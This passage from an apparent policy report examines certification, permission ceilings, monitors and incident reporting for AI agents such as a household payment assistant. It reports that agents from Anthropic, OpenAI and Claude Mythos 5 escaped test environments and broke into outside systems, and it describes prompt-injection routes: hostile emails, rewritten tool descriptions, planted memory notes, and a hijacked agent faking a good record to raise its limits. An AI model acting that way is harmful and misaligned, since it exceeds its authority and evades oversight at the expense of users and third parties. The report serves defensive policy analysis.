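Nannini and colleagues point out that the Blue Guide's test fits this kind of drift badly because it assumes that a modification happens at a particular moment. An agent's memory builds up gradually, and nobody supplies the product again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

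### Earned authority below a fixed ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, July 2026) asks when a user's permission for an agent should remain valid after the agent changes. The paper separates the limit on what the agent can do from the list of changes it can undergo without losing that permission.

When the user grants permission, the system fixes a ceiling, B, which contains every effect the agent may ever have. It also fixes a smaller set of permissions that are active at the start. The agent's software can later propose a different set, and a monitor outside the agent's control applies one rule:

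active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what is in both sets. The active permissions can shrink at any time, but they can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, and never past B.

The household assistant might start with a limit of €20 per payment, below its €100 ceiling. After 50 orders without a complaint, the host could raise the limit to €50. If the assistant then asked for €150, the rule would cap it at €100, and it would block a request to send email, which isn't in B. Zhang and Zhang warn that an agent may be able to create its own good record. A hijacked assistant could place 50 tiny orders and then misuse the higher limit. The guaranteed maximum is therefore €100, whatever the assistant's record. Guaranteeing a lower maximum would need evidence that the agent can't produce itself, such as an independent test or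 fresh approval from the owner.

The second part of the grant is the transition envelope, a list of the changes that the permission can survive. The owner's grant might survive a new version of the shopping list but not a new model. If the maker then switched models, the monitor would suspend the grant before the next payment, even one of €5. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch:

- the model, instructions or memory that control the agent;
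- its tools and credentials;
- other agents to which it delegates work;
- the stage of the task, such as moving from browsing to buying;
- outside content that becomes part of its lasting instructions;
- the software that enforces the limits.

The fourth would be easy to overlook, because the agent itself may not have changed at all.

The paper proves that no change can take the agent's effects beyond the ceiling, provided four assumptions hold. Every protected action must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. Any authority the agent passes on must stay within the ceiling. The monitor's description of an action must also include everything the action will do, which is hard to guarantee for tools that other companies run. The paper contains no measurements, so it is unclear how often a real system would suspend agents after harmless changes.

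### Certifying only the ceiling

A certifier could certify an agent's permission ceiling, meaning the most the agent is allowed to do, and reassess the product only when that ceiling rises. Makers could then update their agents as often as they liked. The main advantage is that a laboratory can test the ceiling reliably without the model, so the result stays valid however often the model changes.

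"Rises" needs a precise definition because permissions don't form a single scale. If the maker replaced the assistant's access to email with access to the owner's calendar, the new ceiling would be neither higher nor lower than the old one. A maker should therefore be able to skip reassessment only if the old ceiling already includes every permission in the new one.

The table applies the rule to the household assistant.

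| Change | Reassessed? | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The maker raises the daily limit from €200 to €300 | Yes | – |
| The maker replaces email access with calendar access | Yes | – |
| The maker replaces the model | No | The new model follows more hostile emails |
| The maker edits the model's instructions | No | The assistant makes worse purchases within its limits |
| The shop rewrites its tool's description | No | The description contains harmful instructions |
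| The shop changes only the tool's code | No | The tool sends data somewhere new |
| The assistant's memory grows | No | A planted note affects later payments |
| The maker updates the host | No | A programming fault disables a limit |

The problem in the last row is the easiest to fix. The certificate depends on the host's code, so software should rerun the forged tool calls from the laboratory's initial tests after every change to that code. It can do this in minutes.

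Replacing the model with a worse one is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, and each one that succeeds costs its owner €100. If 0.1% succeed against the original model, the owner would lose about €100 a year. If 5% succeed against its replacement, the loss would be about €5,000. A monthly limit of €400 would reduce that only to €4,800 a year, so even with the limit working as intended, the owner would lose almost 50 times as much as before. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover whether an action serves the user's intent, or whether information leaks from one permitted action to another.

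Makers would also have a reason to request higher limits than they currently need. A company that expected to add support for expensive purchases in two years could certify a €5,000 limit now and avoid a second assessment. The scheme could discourage this by requiring more testing for higher limits and by showing the limit on the label, where €5,000 would put off many buyers.

A better rule would combine the ceiling with a cheaper test of each new model. The maker would run a fixed number of hostile emails before release, and the registry would show the new result. Allowing no failures would be even harsher here than in a single test. If each of 20 models had to pass 300 trials without a failure, an assistant with a steady failure rate of 0.1% would have only about a 0.25% chance of passing them all. The scheme would have to run more trials per model and allow a few failures.

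### Reporting prompt injection

Security reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

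| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

This timetable works well for a flaw such as a hidden administrator password. The manufacturer learns that attackers are using it, warns the authorities, issues a patch and closes the case. The timetable works less well for prompt injection, which attackers use constantly and no patch fully fixes.

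Prompt injection could count as a single vulnerability in the assistant. The maker would then report it once, after the first successful attack, and might never have to file the final report, because no full remedy would become available. The authorities would learn very little from this. Alternatively, each new wording that works could count as a separate vulnerability. Suppose a million assistants each receive ten hostile emails a year, and 0.1% of those emails succeed. There would be 10,000 successful attacks a year, or about 27 a day. If most used different wording, the maker would have to file many early warnings every day, and an important one could easily go unnoticed.

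A workable rule would treat an attack as urgent when it defeats a limit the maker has declared. If an email got the assistant to pay €500, or to skip the approval step, the host would have a fault that the maker could fix. A new technique should also be treated as urgent if it succeeds far more often than the certified failure rate allows, because other makers could warn their customers or block it. The maker could report the remaining attacks as monthly totals to show whether the problem was growing. None of this is in the Act, so the Commission would have to set it out in guidance.

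The same uncertainty affects whether agents can be sold. A strict reading of Annex I's rule against selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities would ban every agent that reads email. But the rule depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a regulator could accept a small remaining risk if firm limits contained the damage. Nannini and colleagues found that the general standards now in preparation cover conventional security failures but not prompt injection, so those standards won't resolve the uncertainty.

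The Act's reporting rules fit the UK institute's July incident even less well. The rules are written for cases where outsiders attack a product, but in this incident the product, Claude Mythos 5, was the attacker. No malicious actor had directed it, so nobody had exploited a vulnerability in it, and the intended victim wasn't one of its users.

### Fines and lawsuits

Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords in consumer connected products and required a contact for vulnerability reports and a stated minimum support period. The Act covers physical products, so it wouldn't apply to a software-only assistant. Its maximum fine is a larger share of revenue than the EU's.

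| | Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for a company with annual sales of 2 million | €15 million | £10 million |
| Maximum for a company with annual sales of 10 billion | €250 million | £400 million |
| Continuing breach | No separate daily fine in the Act | Up to £20,000 a day |

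Either maximum could put a start-up out of business, though authorities must take the circumstances into account. The EU law exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Its article on fines doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duties began.

Companies that join the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark programme must follow its rules, but doing so gives them no safe harbour from lawsuits. The FCC also declined to override state law, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, so a manufacturer could face claims under different rules in different states.

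A broad safe harbour for agent makers would be a mistake, because a maker could pass one test and then have little reason to watch for later problems. A narrow one would be easier to defend. It could protect a maker from claims that its payment limit was inadequate, provided the limit matched the published ceiling and had worked, but not a maker that had switched to a worse model without retesting.

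The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker can be liable for drift. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money because a financial agent used out-of-date data. That example is doubtful because the directive's recitals exclude purely financial loss, and they would probably also exclude money that the household assistant spent on gift cards for a stranger.

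### Suspending an agent

National authorities can order a manufacturer to fix a product, withdraw it from sale or recall it, but cameras already in people's homes may keep working for years. The suspension of a certified AI agent could take effect within a day if shops required a daily statement of its certification status.

That speed would cause problems for owners who rely on the assistant to pay their bills. The certifier could often lower the ceiling instead. It might set the certified payment limit to zero while the maker dealt with a fault, and let the assistant keep finding bills and comparing prices. This would need no new assessment, because the old ceiling already covered everything the new one allowed. Full withdrawal would make sense if the host's limits had failed altogether, or if the maker refused to fix them. The maker would also need a quick way to appeal, because a mistaken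 suspension lasting a month could put a small company out of business.

### The planned EU investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The investigations may test how far the Commission's powers over AI companies extend. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) described earlier questions from the Commission about how the two companies contain and test their models.

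Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It has little practice in using these powers. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no announced enforcement action under any part of the AI Act.

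The companies may have a defence in the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it puts these tests beyond the Commission's reach. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach real companies, though in Anthropic's four incidents the testers believed they were running a simulation, so the definition does not fit well. The exemption would be harder to apply to any model that was already on sale. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise during development, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to leave all development work unregulated.

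It therefore matters whether the exemption depends on what the testers intended or on what their agents did. If it depends on intent, a company that failed to check its firewall would be in a better legal position than one that deliberately ran a supervised test on the open internet. That would be a poor result, because checking a firewall is easy and the people whose systems the agents entered had no say in the test. A product certificate wouldn't have helped those people either, since it covers what a company sells and these agents were running in tests.

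## Certificates and audits for agents that exist or are proposed

Even without a government scheme, the maker of the household assistant could already apply for AIUC-1, a private certificate written for AI agents, or for a certificate that covers how a company manages or develops AI. Researchers and consumer advocates have proposed others. These schemes assess very different things, and a certificate for a company's procedures may reveal almost nothing about what its agent is permitted to do.

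### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In July 2026 it sent the standard's requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, an AIUC-1 certificate applies to an identified agentic system, which can include the agent's tools, permissions and memory as well as its model.

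Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements in force. Four of them deal directly with permissions:

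- limit the data an agent can reach, according to its task, its role, its user and the context;
- prevent the agent from acting beyond its intended scope and privileges;
- restrict unsafe tool calls;
- have outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a company should take and others that it may take. For tool calls, the company should restrict the agent to approved functions and MCP servers, check the inputs before executing a call, cap transactions and keep logs. AIUC sets no figure for the cap, so the household assistant's €100 payment limit would count, as would a limit of €1 million. The certificate is therefore evidence that a cap exists, but a buyer still has to ask how high it is.

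Several of the most useful measures in AIUC-1 are optional. A company may require human approval for sensitive tools and monitor MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes, which would catch the grocery shop's rewritten description. It may also publish "agent cards" that declare each agent's tools and permissions, the closest thing in AIUC-1 to a permission manifest. However, companies must also limit public disclosure of system configurations in case attackers use them, so a cautious company could easily decide to keep its list of tools private.

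Zeltser, a security executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company also largely decides which of its products to certify, and with which tools and data. Suppose the household assistant's maker also sells an agent that only reads calendars. It could certify the calendar agent and display the mark on its home page, where people shopping for the payment agent would see it too. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

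AIUC-1 handles updates better than a three-year renewal would. The company must name a person to approve important changes, such as a new model, a material edit to the standing instructions, or a change that moves its evaluation results by 10%. It must also run its own tests on these changes before deploying them. If a much worse model gets through, AIUC's quarterly tests should reveal it within about three months. At the pace of Codex's releases in 2025, one or two new models would still reach customers between those tests, checked only by the company. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should reassess an agent after any material change to its model, permissions, memory or approval thresholds. That advice is sound for any certifier, but AIUC-1 does not require an outside test after each change.

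### AIUC's several roles

AIUC also helps companies prepare for its tests. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC usually looks for gaps in a company's controls, helps the company close them and then runs the technical tests, after which an auditor examines the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

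A small company might learn a lot from this help, but AIUC then has to judge whether its own advice worked. The Cyber Trust Mark's administrators must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, which bars certifiers from consulting for their clients. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside check, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Companies seeking certificates also choose their auditors, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. One available auditor is BSI, a British certification company that shares its initials with Germany's cybersecurity agency. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of governance, policies and operational controls, and adversarial testing is a separate part of the certification.

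For Zeltser, the most serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their own business.

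The founders' argument has some precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, from which UL Solutions grew and which began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers. But those insurers had to pay for a burnt building whichever product had started the fire, while AIUC pays nothing when an agent it certified fails unless it also insured that agent. The argument would be stronger if AIUC published how many certificate holders it insures and how much of each loss it bears.

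AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance companies or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". It also said that a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself show that an agent is properly configured at the bank using it. Similarly, if AIUC tests the household assistant with three tools and its owner adds a fourth, the certificate doesn't by itself show that the assistant is properly configured with all four.

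### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, a public list where cloud companies publish evidence of their security and privacy controls. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI. At level 1, a company assesses itself with a questionnaire. Level 2 is based on certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

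An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited certifier first reviews the system's documents and design, then audits how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year.

A company could pass these audits and still sell an agent with far too much access. For the household assistant, an auditor could confirm that the maker has a procedure for setting payment limits and that its staff follow it, but might have no reason to object if they set the limit at €5,000. A bank therefore can't tell from a management certificate how much an agent may spend. Good management still matters, because a maker that changes its model every few weeks has to do most of the retesting itself.

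The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on 30 June that companies in the registry with an AIUC-1 certificate could add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. It promoted the mark as a way to find companies that have "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". That claim is too strong, since even a perfect test result only limits how high an agent's failure rate is likely to be. The Alliance is also one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so its praise isn't entirely independent. It has its own draft scheme for agents.

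### Nemko's AI Trust Mark

Nemko, a Norwegian company that tests and certifies electrical products, offers a mark for products that contain AI. Nemko Digital advertises its *AI Trust Mark* as independent verification that a customer's AI systems meet "the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". On the same page, Nemko explains that it mainly evaluates a company's development process. The mark doesn't include full penetration tests or direct tests of the model, though Nemko says it is exploring ways to add model testing.

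Nemko's seven criteria closely follow the AI Act's headings for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. An assessment takes 4 to 8 weeks for a low-risk system and 10 to 12 weeks for a high-risk one. The mark is valid for two years, with an audit each year. After two years, the company must pass a new assessment to keep it.

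ETSI's method for devices combines a conceptual test of the design with a functional test of the product, while Nemko's mark is largely limited to the conceptual test. An assessor could read how the household assistant is supposed to enforce its €100 limit, but the published process doesn't include trying to pay €101. That omission is harder to excuse than the lack of model tests, because forged tool calls are easy to run and give a clear result.

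### Certificates for separate tasks

A certificate would be worth much more to an agent's maker if shops and other online services had to honour it. Zhang and Xu (2026) propose such a rule in *Delegation Rights*. They start from conflicts such as Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, and ask who should decide whether people may use an agent for something they could do by hand in their own accounts. A platform with the final say could block a rival to its own assistant and call this a security measure, but if users had the final say, the platform and other people would bear some of the risk.

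Under the "Certified Delegation" proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent just because it is automated. It could still refuse an uncertified agent or suspend a certified one for a documented breach. This would go well beyond device certification. The Cyber Trust Mark doesn't require anyone to allow a camera onto a network. The CE marking limits the extra conditions that governments can set, but it doesn't require shops to stock the product.

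Zhang and Xu want certificates to be specific to a task. Approval to compare products would not cover paying for them, and approval to summarise messages would not cover sending them. The standard would be stricter for actions that are irreversible or legally significant, involve substantial money, or could harm other people. The household assistant's maker could therefore start selling price comparison while a certifier was still testing the payment tool.

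The proposal has six groups of requirements:

- **Privacy:** use only the data the task needs, limit storage and sharing, and delete credentials or data when the user withdraws permission.
- **System load:** obey limits on the rate of requests, simultaneous connections and repeated attempts.
- **Authorisation and identity:** confirm the user's explicit permission, stay within the user's own account rights, and disclose automation where it matters to others.
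- **Records:** log permissions, access, times, confirmations and unusual results.
- **Security:** detect anomalies, and have procedures for suspension, reporting, stolen credentials and prompt injection.
- **Liability:** accept responsibility for actions outside the agreed scope, misleading claims and missing logs.

These would make a good outline for a baseline, but a laboratory would need figures to test against. Certifying tasks separately would also miss dangerous combinations, such as one assistant both summarising email and comparing prices on the web, so a certifier would have to approve combinations too.

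Zhang and Xu consider three kinds of certifier. Platforms know their own systems best but may compete with the agents they judge. Governments have more authority but may update their standards too slowly. Independent auditors under public oversight partly avoid both problems. Zhang and Xu favour them where a platform has a reason to exclude rivals, but accept platform review for low-risk uses. In every case they want published standards, logged reasons for refusal and a right of appeal.

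### What the economic model assumes

The proposal includes a model in which a user, an agent maker and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. The user sets up tasks, the maker adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform improves its infrastructure. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. If the platform can block the agent, the user and the maker can earn nothing without its consent, so they expect a smaller share and invest less.

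Agents also cause harm, which falls as the maker's investment, *i*, rises. With the numbers in the paper's main example:

harm = 0.15 / (1 + 2*i*)

A certifier sets the most harm it will accept. The best standard in the example is 0.0305, so the maker has to invest:

*i* = (0.15 / 0.0305 − 1) / 2 ≈ 1.96

In Zhang and Xu's numerical example, the maker would invest 1.01 without certification if the platform were in control and 1.08 if the user were. Total welfare, meaning the value produced minus harm and investment costs, is 8.78 under platform control, 8.99 under user control and 9.86 with certification, compared with an ideal of 10.90. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. Certification beats both alternatives only if the accepted harm lies between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range they tried.

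The model's most questionable assumption is that one kind of investment makes the agent both more useful and safer. This rules out a company that improves its agent's shopping while neglecting security. The harms in the example are also tiny. Compared with user control, certification raises welfare by 0.87 but reduces harm by only about 0.02, so nearly all of the benefit comes from a more useful agent. The maker also might not choose to meet the best standard without a subsidy or another incentive.

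Some of the published results don't match the paper's formulas. At the investment levels reported for certification, the formula for output gives about 13.1, but the results table lists 11.52. Recalculating welfare from the reported investments gives roughly 8.6, 8.8 and 9.6, and certification still has the highest welfare. The model explains well why makers invest less when a platform can exclude them at will, but it is very weak evidence that certification would make agents safer.

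### Loyalty to the user

An assistant can stay within its permissions and still serve someone other than its owner. Suppose the maker earns a commission from one grocery shop, and the assistant orders there although another approved shop is cheaper. The payment is below €100 and the payee is on the approved list, so the host would allow it.

Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on certifying "loyal" agents. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, held the workshop with the GliaNet Alliance, which asks companies to pledge fiduciary duties to their users. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming its user or must advance the user's interests. Some wanted three levels of loyalty, while others wanted a pass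 or fail.

They also discussed who could issue the certificate. Consumer Reports could lead, or supporters could found a professional association or start a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. The participants preferred to build on existing technical standards, such as those of the engineering association IEEE. So far they have produced a list of next steps, including research into which marks consumers understand, but no working scheme.

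Consumer Reports would be more independent than AIUC because it buys the products it reviews and accepts no advertising, though it would lose some of that independence if makers paid it for certificates. It could test at least one part of loyalty by offering the assistant identical groceries from two shops, only one of which pays the maker a commission, and comparing the assistant's choices over several hundred orders. A certificate could also require the maker to disclose every such payment, which is much easier to check than why an agent chose a shop.

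### Guidance on identity and access

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The same month, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, limit their access, trace their actions to a responsible person and reduce the damage from prompt injection. The technologies under consideration include OAuth and MCP.

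A certificate for agents would depend on this work, though the work itself certifies nothing. A shop must be able to identify an agent before it can look up the agent's certification status. The concept paper mainly concerns agents that organisations use on their own systems. The household assistant has a harder task because it must identify itself to shops that have never dealt with its maker.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary guidance advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also covers technical controls, testing and users' responsibilities. The framework deals with permissions more directly than a general management standard does. It has no label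 or laboratory test, although another Singaporean agency already runs the four-level device label and would know how to add them.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written record, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, of what an agent is authorised to do in a particular deployment. The Forum compares the process to giving a new employee duties, access and a supervisor, and presents the profile as an early step towards a standard. A maker's permission manifest would be a useful starting point for such a profile. A hospital, for example, could copy the manifest, remove the payment tool and approve the rest.

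### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to appoint outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

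These auditors will examine companies, not the permissions of individual agents. They could find that OpenAI has a sound procedure for approving new products without checking whether ChatGPT's agent mode asks before it uses Gmail. The accord also doesn't cover a start-up that rents a model from one of the six and builds a household assistant around it. The start-up could still benefit if the auditors published their findings, because it has little chance of inspecting its model supplier.

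### Comparison with device certification

The table compares the schemes that issue certificates, and Zhang and Xu's proposal, with the parts of device certification.

| Part | Device schemes | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI, level 2 | Nemko's AI Trust Mark | Certified Delegation (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A product and the parts its maker controls | An agent and the tools its maker selects | A company's management of AI | The development process behind a product | One kind of task in a user's account |
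| Requirements | A published baseline | 51 requirements, with no fixed payment limit | ISO/IEC 42001 | Seven areas, similar to the AI Act's | Six areas, without detailed tests |
| Declared access | MUD files, which few makers publish | Optional agent cards | No list of an agent's permissions | Technical documentation, but no permission manifest | The task and the user's authorisation |
| Testing | The maker or a laboratory | AIUC tests the agent every three months; auditors review controls yearly | An accredited certifier audits the management system | Nemko reviews documents and processes | Preferably independent auditors under public oversight |
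| Label | A logo, a level or the CE marking | A mark, which can appear in the STAR Registry | An entry in the STAR Registry | A mark | Protected access to online services |
| Follow-up | Market surveillance, and renewal in some schemes | Expires after 12 months; needs quarterly tests | Expires after three years; yearly audits | Expires after two years; yearly audits | Suspension for documented breaches, with a right of appeal |

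None of these schemes yet requires a public permission manifest that a laboratory has tested line by line. None has a rule for dangerous combinations of tools, or a signed status that a bank could check each time an agent connects. The private certifiers can withdraw their certificates, but they can't order an unsafe agent off the market as a market surveillance authority can with a camera. AIUC could add a tested public manifest most easily. Its auditors already look for transaction caps and lists of approved tools, so it could make agent cards compulsory and publish the limits it has tested.
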